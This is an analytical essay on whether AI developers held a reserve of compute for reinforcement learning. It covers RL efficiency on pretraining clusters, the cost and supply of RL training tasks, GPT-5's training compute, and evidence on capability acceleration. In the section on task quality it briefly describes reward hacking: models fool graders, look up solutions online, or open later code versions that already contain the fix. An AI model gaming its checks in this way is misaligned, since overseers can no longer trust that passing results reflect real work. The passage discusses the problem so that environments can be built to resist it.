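If a developer has room to increase its RL compute 20-fold but reserves half the budget for pretraining its next base model, it can increase RL compute only 10-fold. A company in DeepSeek's position could therefore have repeated OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3 about once before it needed more hardware.

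### What outsiders could know

Anyone following the field in early 2025 could have known that a reserve existed. Amodei said companies were working towards spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL. By Epoch AI's conversion, that would buy more than 1e26 FLOP, so he evidently thought all RL runs up to January 2025 had used much less compute than the largest pretraining runs.

Outsiders had no reliable measure of the reserve's size. From January 2025, the best public figure for a leading reasoning model was Erdil's 20%, which implied a headroom of only 6. DeepSeek's true headroom was more than three times that. Its chip time became widely known only in September, when *Nature* published the company's paper, as Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported. xAI had claimed parity two months earlier, so at least one company had used its reserve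 before the public could properly measure one.

For some companies, even the size of pretraining was uncertain. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and based the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had little more than comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and its estimate of total training compute ranges from 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. The other two estimates are also for total training. An RL share calculated from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet range could be wrong by a factor of nine, without counting the uncertainty in the RL compute.

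Public research was also far behind in scale. The longest run that Khatri and colleagues reported in October 2025 took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, though on faster chips. Grok 4's RL stage had probably used about a thousand times as much chip time. Outsiders therefore had no experiments at that scale to check the companies' claims against.

The reserve was hidden only from outsiders. Each company knew its own RL share and could plan around it, but had to guess its rivals' shares. Investors and forecasters had to guess every company's share, so a company could surprise them with a tenfold increase in RL compute that needed little new hardware.

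### Parity on a small base model

Parity between RL and pretraining takes far more RL compute for Grok 4 than for a model with a small pretraining run. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.66 million H800-hours, which a cluster of 200,000 similar chips could supply in a little over 13 hours at the same efficiency. Matching V3's pretraining with RL would take about 3e24 FLOP, less than 1% of the roughly 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4.

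The same applies to other compact models. Microsoft AI pretrained the base of MAI-Thinking-1, which uses about 35 billion parameters per token, on 33.55 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 7e24 FLOP. For a model of this size, a long RL run could bring RL compute close to pretraining compute and still use only a small part of the largest clusters' capacity.

Cursor's announcement of parity doesn't name Composer 1.5's base model, so the compute for Composer 1.5 in FLOP is unknown. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that uses 32 billion parameters per token. Cursor first continued its pretraining, mostly on code, and then applied large-scale RL. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2, but compute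 could have grown by much more or much less than the number of tasks.

Cursor is now working with SpaceXAI to train a much bigger model from scratch, using ten times more total compute, and has access to a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. Its RL compute can grow far beyond the level at which Composer 1.5 reached parity, but pretraining now takes up part of the larger budget.

If Todd's October 2026 estimate that RL is now the majority of training compute holds for most leading models, their headroom is below 2, so reallocating pretraining compute would less than double their RL compute. A company that already spends as much compute on RL as on pretraining for a small model can still increase RL a hundredfold if it gets access to a much larger cluster. That growth depends on someone having built the cluster, and on how well machines designed for pretraining can run RL.

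## Whether a pretraining cluster can do RL efficiently

The same chips can run pretraining and RL, but they do much less arithmetic per hour in RL, as R1-Zero's 2% utilization showed. The amount of RL a developer gets from each chip-hour moved from pretraining depends on why this gap exists and how much of it engineers can close.

### One step of each kind

In a pretraining step, every chip does the same kind of work. The text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a passage at once, predicting each from the ones before it. The chips then calculate the errors, combine the resulting corrections and update the parameters.

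An RL step has to generate its own text before it can update the model's parameters. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a loop with three parts. Some chips, the generators, run copies of the current model to produce a group of rollouts, usually 8 or 16, for each task. The environment runs and scores them, for instance by executing a program and counting the tests it passes. Other chips, the trainers, compare the rollouts in each group and update the parameters. They send the new parameters to the generators, and the loop starts again.

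RL and pretraining look similar in FLOP per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it, for a total of 8, compared with 6 in pretraining. Some RL algorithms also run each token through a fixed reference copy of the model, which adds 2 more.

Generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic, but it takes 50 to 80% of the time in a step, according to *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Jet-RL* (2026) found that it took more than 70% of training time for an 8-billion-parameter model once rollouts were longer than 8,000 tokens.

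### Why generation leaves chips idle

A model generates tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. For every token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and performs two operations with each. At 16-bit precision a parameter is two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes. When generating a single rollout, it would therefore be limited by memory speed and run at about 0.3% of its peak.

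The solution is to generate many rollouts together, so that each parameter the chip fetches serves all of them. *TAILROLL* (2026) found that each of 256 simultaneous requests ran at half the speed of a request running alone, so total output was 128 times higher. But each rollout also needs its own memory for a cache of intermediate results from its earlier tokens, and the chip has to read that cache too. As rollouts get longer, fewer fit in memory and each one slows down.

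A cluster can be good at pretraining a large model and bad at generating with it if each of its servers has too little memory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, gives an example. At 16-bit precision, the Beam model nearly fills the memory of four Nvidia B300 chips, leaving room for only 213,000 tokens of cache. Eight chips have room for 11.7 million. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, four chips could work on 2 at a time and eight chips on 117.

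### Waiting for the longest rollout

Rollouts also vary widely in length. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% were more than ten times as long as the median. In Beam's RL run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took over an hour. About one training step in five used a rollout that had taken more than six hours.

With these figures, a batch of 512 rollouts would almost certainly contain one that took over an hour. If the trainers had to wait for the whole batch, most generators would have little to do for much of that time. Extra chips wouldn't help, because the tokens in a rollout are generated one after another. Dropping would save time, but Hu and colleagues argue that the slow rollouts contain the most useful reasoning, and that training only on the quick ones biases the model.

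*Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from Ai2, reports that up to 54% of generation compute would have been wasted if the places of finished rollouts had stayed empty until the batch was complete. The average rollout had 14,628 tokens, while the longest had about 32,000. Ai2 avoided this waste by starting a new rollout whenever one finished. Even so, with 20 servers generating and 8 training, the training servers waited for data 75% of the time, equivalent to leaving 6 of the 28 servers idle.

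Chen and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained open models on coding tasks. In one run, 192 chips generated rollouts and 64 trained the model. The training chips waited 30% of the time and reached 10.5% utilization. Averaged over all 256 chips and including the arithmetic of generation, utilization was about 2.5 to 3.5%, hardly better than R1-Zero's. In another run, the tasks were too easy. Every attempt succeeded on 55% of the problems, so the model learned nothing from them. The training chips ran short of useful rollouts and waited 74% of the time. These were short experiments with open-source software, and a large developer that spends months on tuning should do better.

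### Ordinary processors

A coding agent also needs a computer to work on, so each rollout gets at least one sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can edit files and run programs without damaging anything else. Most environments run on servers that have only ordinary processors (CPUs), according to Patel and Kourabi. Pretraining needs few such servers.

DeepSeek needed millions of sandboxes at once for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The company raised the number each server could run from about 1,000 to more than 2,500, so a million sandboxes need 400 servers instead of 1,000. Cursor's system for Composer 2 managed hundreds of thousands of sandboxes per cluster and could start more than 500 a second.

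Chen and colleagues had no such system when they tried to run 960 rollouts at once, and some sandboxes failed to start while others took an hour. The cause was a limit on their cloud provider account. CPU servers are cheap compared with GPUs and easy to rent, so a developer switching to RL mainly needed time to build and debug the software that manages them.

### What parity means in each unit

If Grok 4's parity between RL and pretraining was in GPU-time, its RL used fewer FLOP than its pretraining. Nesov estimated about five times fewer, based on xAI charging five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

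Measured speeds suggest a smaller difference. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a server with eight H100s could process 52,300 input tokens a second or generate 22,300 output tokens a second, a ratio of 2.3. But the test used inputs of only 2,000 tokens, and generation slows in the much longer rollouts of RL.

The ratio also applies only to generation, whereas RL includes training too. Suppose the trainers are as efficient as in pretraining and generation is g times less efficient. For each token, training then takes 6 units of chip time and generation takes 2g, while the chips perform 8 units of arithmetic. With equal GPU-time, RL's FLOP as a fraction of pretraining's are

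8 / (6 + 2g)

If generation is 2.3 times less efficient than training, the measured ratio, RL performs about 75% as many FLOP as pretraining. With a ratio of 5, it performs 50% as many, which matches the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilization ranges. It would fall to Nesov's 20% if the ratio were 17 or if the chips spent much of their time waiting. R1-Zero's utilization was less than a tenth of its base model's, so 20% is plausible for Grok 4, but it doesn't follow from the prices alone.

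The choice of unit changes the apparent headroom of a model at parity in GPU-time:

| RL FLOP as a share of pretraining FLOP | Headroom calculated in FLOP | Actual increase if RL also gets all of pretraining's chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 6 times | 2 times |

Chip time is the limit, so the sixfold figure would hold only if chips ran as fast in RL as they did in pretraining. If RL performs 20 to 50% as many FLOP in the same time, the chip time of a 1e26 FLOP pretraining run would provide only 2e25 to 5e25 FLOP of RL, and a ceiling based on the pretraining FLOP count would be too high.

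Better efficiency adds to the headroom. If engineers double RL's utilization, a developer that splits its compute equally between pretraining and RL can do twice as much RL without moving any chips, and four times as much if it also moves all its pretraining chips to RL.

By late 2026, Reflection had pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then run RL for about four weeks on up to 10,496 chips, of which 8,576 generated rollouts. If all 10,496 ran throughout, RL used about 2.2 times as much GPU-time as pretraining. Moving all the pretraining GPU-time to RL would then have increased RL's total by a factor of about 1.5, which is the headroom.

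### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous RL is the most widely used remedy for the waiting. The generators never stop, and the trainers use whichever rollouts are ready. After each update, the trainers send out the new parameters, which the generators in many systems load in the middle of a rollout. One long rollout can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model. In Beam's run, the average token came from a version five updates old.

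Reported gains vary widely. On 128 chips, Hu and colleagues processed up to 2.12 times as many tokens per second as with synchronous training. On 4,096 accelerators, generation was 3.6 times faster for mathematics and reasoning with tools, and up to 6.2 times faster for agents. If generation originally took 50 to 80% of each step, whole steps would be about 1.6 to 3 times faster. *Relax* (2026) cites a gain of up to 2.77 times for another system, AReaL. *LoongSage* (2026) measured a much smaller gain on 16 chips, where steps were 22 to 26% shorter, allowing about 30% more steps an hour.

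Asynchronous training doesn't seem to limit what the model can eventually learn, provided the rollouts aren't too old. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, a maximum lag of eight steps worked best. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a trade-off in which trainers still wait for long rollouts if the permitted lag is too short, but training becomes unstable if it is too long. DeepSeek also found that with asynchronous training, short rollouts finish first and dominate the early batches, so its system can discard some of them.

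Asynchronous training also doesn't guarantee that the chips stay busy. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 steps in the runs where the trainers waited 30% and 74% of the time. If the generators are too slow, the trainers run out of work no matter how much lag is allowed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes avoiding this by having the same chips alternate between generation and training. When enough rollouts are ready, training interrupts generation, which later resumes from the token where it stopped.

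### Lower precision and larger shared memory

Storing each parameter in fewer bytes also speeds up generation. Going from 16 to 8 bits could at best double its speed, but *FP8-RL* (2026) measured a gain of at most 44%. If generation takes 70% of a step, a 44% gain shortens the whole step by about a fifth.

Rounding changes the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so training uses rollouts from a slightly different model, which can destabilize it. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that the mismatch shrinks when both generation and training use 8 bits.

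Cursor went further with Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, it used a 4-bit format for part of the trainers' forward pass to match fast 4-bit generation. It kept 8 bits for the backward pass, which only the trainers perform. When Cursor tried a faster, approximate form of division in the 4-bit conversion, training broke down after about a hundred steps.

Developers can also use the idle arithmetic capacity for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. After training, this speeds up Beam's generation by 1.9 to 3 times without changing the probabilities of its answers.

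Newer servers ease the memory problem. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips closely enough for them to run one model together, with about 13 terabytes of fast memory between them, compared with 1.1 terabytes in a server with eight H200s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each GB200 chip generated 4.8 times as many output tokens as an H100 and processed 3.8 times as many input tokens.

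Some of that gain comes from lower precision. Without the lower precision, output was about 3.3 times higher. The new chip is rated about 2.5 times faster, so utilization in generation improved by only about 30%. A developer also had to buy these servers, so they don't count toward a reserve of machines it already owned.

### Where RL is easier to place

In pretraining, all the chips have to combine their corrections to the model's weights at every step, so they need very fast connections and are usually at one site. A fault in one part can stop the whole run. Beam's pretraining restarted 103 times, typically losing about an hour each time.

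Generators need the latest parameters and send back finished rollouts, but they don't need to exchange corrections with one another. If a group of them fails, the rest can carry on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that asynchronous training makes it easier to use several data centers, because the trainers can send out new parameters less often.

When Cursor trained Composer 2 with RL, it generated rollouts in clusters across the United States and Europe. The model has about a trillion parameters, so a full 16-bit copy would take up roughly 2 terabytes. But one step of RL changes the parameters so little that Cursor could compress the differences to a few gigabytes. It uploaded them to ordinary cloud storage after every step, and each cluster downloaded them.

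DeepSeek's system can also suspend rollouts when another job needs the chips and resume them later, so RL can use chips that would otherwise sit idle in a shared cluster.

About four fifths of the chips in Beam's RL run were generators. If that is typical, most of an RL run can use clusters too small or too scattered to pretrain a frontier model. A developer could then expand RL considerably while its largest cluster kept pretraining.

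## Whether there were enough tasks, experiments and time

A developer with plenty of chips for RL still needs tasks for its model to attempt. Pretraining could draw on most of the public internet, but somebody has to build most RL tasks, along with the software and graders those tasks need. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, give examples such as fixing a bug so that failing tests pass, finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a copy of Airbnb, and building a pivot table in a copy of Excel.

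### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, every attempt in a group of 16 fails 72% of the time, compared with 27% for a group of 64. The hardest useful tasks therefore need the largest groups and the most compute.

Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. Suggestions from the interviews included dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and including some tasks the model can't yet solve, because they become learnable later in the run. If a developer adds compute without adding tasks, the model spends a growing share of its attempts on tasks it can already solve. That is one reason Khatri and colleagues' curves levelled off.

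A faulty grader does more damage than a shortage of tasks. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 solves the task and three fool the grader. All four get the same advantage of about +1.7, so training reinforces cheating three times as often as solving, and more compute makes the model better at cheating. The interviewees said resistance to this problem, called reward hacking, was the most important quality of an environment. In coding tasks, for example, a model can look up the solution online or open a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes.

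### How much compute a task uses

How much a developer should pay for a good task depends on how much compute it will spend on that task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), whose company, Mechanize, sells RL tasks, estimated the cost of that compute in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They reported that in August 2025 an attempt at a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens and that this number was growing fivefold a year, so they expected attempts to take 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, one attempt would cost $7.50. A group of 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400.

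Greenblatt's estimate was lower. He put the cost of a long attempt at a hard software task at $0.10 to $1, and the number of attempts over the task's life at 100 to 1,000. He pointed out that many RL tasks are short, and that developers can easily charge customers three times what the compute costs them.

| Estimate | Cost of one attempt | Attempts over the task's life | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
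| Mechanize, for August 2025 | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Mechanize, a year later | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| The same, with groups of 16 | $7.50 | 80 | $600 |
| Greenblatt, low end | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| Greenblatt, high end | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

The third row is there because Erdil and colleagues took their group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 used 16. A group size of 64 is still reasonable for hard tasks, given what the interviewees said about success rates.

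The two estimates lead to different budgets for environments. Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize argue that compute and tasks are complements, so a developer that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task wastes most of the compute. They predicted that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task, about as much as they spend on the compute. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, or even less, because companies know how to buy more chips quickly but not how to buy more good tasks. An RL stage the size of Grok 4's would use about $250 million of compute at $2 per chip-hour, so its tasks would cost roughly $250 million by Mechanize's estimate and $25 million or less by Greenblatt's.

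Cheaper attempts don't ease a shortage of tasks, because the same budget gets through more of them. At $480 per task, a $250 million run would use about 520,000 tasks once each. At Greenblatt's $0.10 to $1 per attempt, with the same number of attempts per task, it would use 4 to 39 million. A developer with fewer tasks would have to make more attempts at each one or repeat them.

Whether tasks run short also depends on how fast RL compute grows. At the pace of growth from o1 to o3, it would increase a thousandfold in a year. If attempts get five times longer over that year and the compute per token stays the same, longer attempts account for only a factor of 5. The remaining factor of 200 has to come from more tasks, larger groups or more repetition. Once RL has caught up with the largest training runs and grows about fourfold a year, longer attempts alone could use all of the added compute.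 A shortage of tasks is therefore most likely to hold RL back during the catch-up, which is when the overhang argument predicts a jump.

### How the supply grew

By January 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments, nearly all startups with fewer than 20 employees. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds, which comes to several million dollars. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Such a copy might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one.

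The interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. This range includes Mechanize's figure for August 2025 but is mostly below the few thousand dollars Mechanize expected a year later. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. If Anthropic's was 40% of that, roughly the ratio of the two companies' cloud bills in 2025, $1 billion would be about 13% of Anthropic's research compute spending. The proportion would be higher for RL compute alone, so the spending Anthropic discussed seems to fall between Greenblatt's tenth and Mechanize's near-equality.

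Software can also produce tasks. SemiAnalysis describes SWE-rebench, a public collection that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It keeps a change only if some tests fail before it and pass afterwards, and no working test breaks. About 5%, or 21,336 tasks, passed all the filters. Developers can get more tasks from the same code by having a model introduce new bugs. Private code is valuable for this purpose, and SemiAnalysis believes buyers are acquiring defunct startups for their code.

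DeepSeek built most of its supply this way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 tasks for agents: 50,275 in web search, 24,667 in software engineering, 5,908 that require running code to solve a problem, and 4,417 general tasks. For the general tasks, a model also built the 1,827 environments. It collected data on a subject such as travel, wrote tools for using the data, and created a simple task with a solution and a program to check it. It then made the task harder step by step, adding tools when necessary. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. In one example, which is hard to solve but easy to check, the model has to plan a three-day trip in which the budget for restaurants and attractions depends on the price of the hotel.

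These general tasks were only 5% of the total, but in an experiment, RL on them alone substantially improved DeepSeek's model on three tests of tool use, while RL on only code and search tasks did not. The general tasks were also difficult. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% on the first try and GPT-5 solved 62%. These results are evidence against Mechanize's prediction that developers would move away from automatically generated tasks. They also show that adding more tasks of the same kind may not be enough, because a model needs variety to improve at other kinds of work.

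DeepSeek had a large supply of tasks for its budget, but the same supply could be too small for a company with a much larger cluster. DeepSeek's post-training took at least 266,000 chip-hours, or about $530,000 at $2 an hour. Even if DeepSeek had spent all of that on its 85,000 agent tasks, it would have spent only about $6 per task. Spending as much as xAI did on Grok 4's RL on the same tasks would come to about $2,900 per task, which would require far longer attempts or hundreds of times as many.

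By early 2026 the difficulty was expanding the supply of tasks without lowering their quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another interviewee worried that contractors were using language models to do the work. A researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", mostly buggy copies of websites.

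### Time that more chips can't save

An RL run consists of thousands of updates, one after another. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, each took an average of 69 seconds. Updates can't come that quickly if attempts take an hour, as the slower ones in Beam's run did, and the developer can train only on recent attempts. A maximum lag of eight updates worked best for Khatri and colleagues. At that setting, eight updates have to take at least as long as the slowest attempt the developer wants to keep. For one-hour attempts, that means at least 7.5 minutes per update, so R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take at least 54 days instead of about 8. More chips allow more attempts per update, but they don't shorten the run unless the developer discards slow attempts or accepts older ones.

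Building the tasks takes time too. The experts who write them usually work on contracts of at least three months, according to SemiAnalysis. If RL compute kept growing as fast as it did from o1 to o3, it would increase almost sixfold during a three-month contract.

### The case of GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the closest thing to a natural test of fast reallocation. OpenAI had a working RL method, a large pretrained model (GPT-4.5) and far more chips than either needed. Each earlier whole-numbered version of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

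In Epoch AI's illustration, the returns from the new RL methods let OpenAI cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. That explains the smaller base model, but OpenAI could still have increased post-training until total spending matched GPT-4.5's. On the same figures, this would have meant raising post-training from $2 million to $182 million, or 91 times as much, which is close to the hundredfold increase that was available according to the overhang argument. OpenAI could also have applied its new RL methods to GPT-4.5 itself.

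Epoch AI gives three reasons why OpenAI did neither. RL at that scale would have taken more experiments than the company had compute or time for, especially on a large model, which is slower and more expensive to run in each environment. It would also have needed high-quality training tasks that OpenAI didn't have. Finally, OpenAI was in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5.

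OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because the company could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one. But that would have added another step to a rushed schedule, so the effects of cost and time are hard to separate.

The outcome supports part of the overhang argument. Within months, OpenAI used RL on a smaller model to beat GPT-4.5 at useful tasks such as coding and search, with less training compute. But although it had the chips, it apparently couldn't use as much compute for RL in that time as it had used to train GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI is right about the reasons, OpenAI ran short of tasks, experiments and time well before it ran short of hardware.

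OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's explanation of why GPT-5 used less is an inference. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, but OpenAI keeps the family tree secret, so outsiders have to guess which base model GPT-5 used. It is more certain that GPT-5 used less compute than why it did. If the base was GPT-4o, pretraining took at most 5e25 FLOP. Even if RL used twice as much as pretraining, the top of Epoch AI's assumed range, GPT-5 took at most 1.5e26 FLOP in total, half of Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5's pretraining. With a much larger base, GPT-5 could have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

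In November 2026, OpenAI released data that bear on the size of the base. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its base models predict code from its own repositories, measured by log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, which was larger, is the exception.

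This fits the view that GPT-5 had a weaker base than GPT-4.5, but it doesn't measure compute. As methods improve, a developer can reach the same error with less training, so GPT-5's base could have taken less compute than GPT-4's. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement.

OpenAI may have used a small base because it couldn't scale up pretraining. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI tried for two years and failed, then solved its problems and used a "compute overhang" in 2026 to train much bigger models quickly. If so, OpenAI didn't simply choose RL over pretraining. But failed pretraining would have left even more compute for RL in 2025, which makes it more significant that OpenAI didn't scale RL to GPT-4.5's size. The return to pretraining is also consistent with Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that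 OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Compute outside the final run

The compute used for experiments may be a separate reserve. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with their spending on the final training runs of released models. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come partly from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

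| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Growth in final runs if they took all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 times |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 times |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 times |

The reserve looks very large for RL alone. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining, RL in those runs took less than 1% of the company's research compute. Greenblatt's ceiling for RL after o3, about $830 million, equaled two months of OpenAI's research compute at the 2024 rate, or about five weeks at the $9 billion projected for 2025.

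Most of this compute was probably needed to make RL work, although some went to basic research and to models the companies never released. Even Khatri and colleagues, who worked on a far smaller scale, needed about three times as much compute for experiments as for their longest run. OpenAI's choice to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its research budget almost doubled in 2025, also suggests this. Epoch AI estimates that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

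Some of the compute used for experiments could still be a real reserve, at least for a while. A company can postpone basic research for a few months to make one run larger, though it will have fewer new methods later. A company that follows the leaders can also skip experiments they have already done. MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs, which seems to support this, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Denain and Wu find that MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes those models' experiments. Z.ai, also a follower, spent about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the evidence is too weak to show how much experimentation a follower avoids.

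These are also shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the same money would buy more computation in a large pretraining run. The gain would be smaller in RL, which also uses chips inefficiently.

### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

A developer that had used up its own reserve could still rent chips from others. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, out of 12 to 16 million in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the total. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and AI for images, biology and robotics.

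OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's computing power was rising. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates held and Anthropic matched OpenAI's, the two companies would have 20 to 27% of the total by the end of 2026. Starting from 20%, they would reach about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. Anthropic also agreed in 2026 to rent capacity from a rival, xAI. It would get all of the Colossus 1 data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

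Such deals let a company run more RL than its own chips allow, but it has to pay for every extra hour of compute and still needs tasks to fill it. Developers also can't keep expanding this way indefinitely, because once the leading ones use most of the world's AI compute, their own can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, from around $1 trillion in 2027.

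## Whether capabilities jumped, and whether they slowed afterwards

Each of the three views implies a different path for AI progress. If developers could quickly turn a large reserve into better capabilities, capabilities should have jumped in 2025, as they moved compute to RL. If the reserve was real but small, progress should have sped up for a year or two, then slowed again as RL compute neared parity with pretraining compute. If RL compute has only a weak effect, as Ord's slopes suggest, models should have improved mainly by thinking longer, at a rising cost per answer.

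### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two were indices the researchers built themselves, one based on mathematics tests and one on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

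They fitted eight curves to each measure. A straight line stands for constant progress. Another option was a line with one break, and five more curves bend upwards at different rates, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The eighth option was a pair of separate lines:

non-reasoning models: score = a₁ + b₁ × time

reasoning models: score = a₂ + b₂ × time

The gap between the two lines when reasoning models first appeared is a one-off jump, and b₂ / b₁ is the factor by which progress sped up.

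A flexible curve can fit past data well just by following the noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, measured the curve's forecast errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. The method is called expanding-window cross-validation.

Three of the four measures had accelerated, and the pair of lines forecast them best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The finding held under four ways of choosing which models to include. But on any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves forecast about as well as the pair of lines, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

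WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

The jump in capabilities came too early to confirm the overhang argument, although both the jump and the steeper trend that followed might seem to support it. A new method caused the jump, which came with the first reasoning models, before developers had moved much compute. At that point RL probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. The large increases in RL compute came later, during the steeper trend. Log-linear returns would produce such a trend if compute grew at a steady rate.

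The study can't show how much of the steeper slope came from RL compute. Within a few months, developers expanded RL, trained models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more inference compute. Reasoning models generally have all three, so a comparison with other models measures only the combined effect. RL also makes longer reasoning more useful, so some of the gain requires both RL and longer reasoning. To separate the effects, a developer would have to train the same base model with different amounts of RL and test each version with the same number of tokens.

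### A gain worth ten times the compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the initial gain as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times as much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's actual compute.

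On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, reasoning training improved scores about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months, and the new method was therefore equivalent to well over a year of ordinary scaling.

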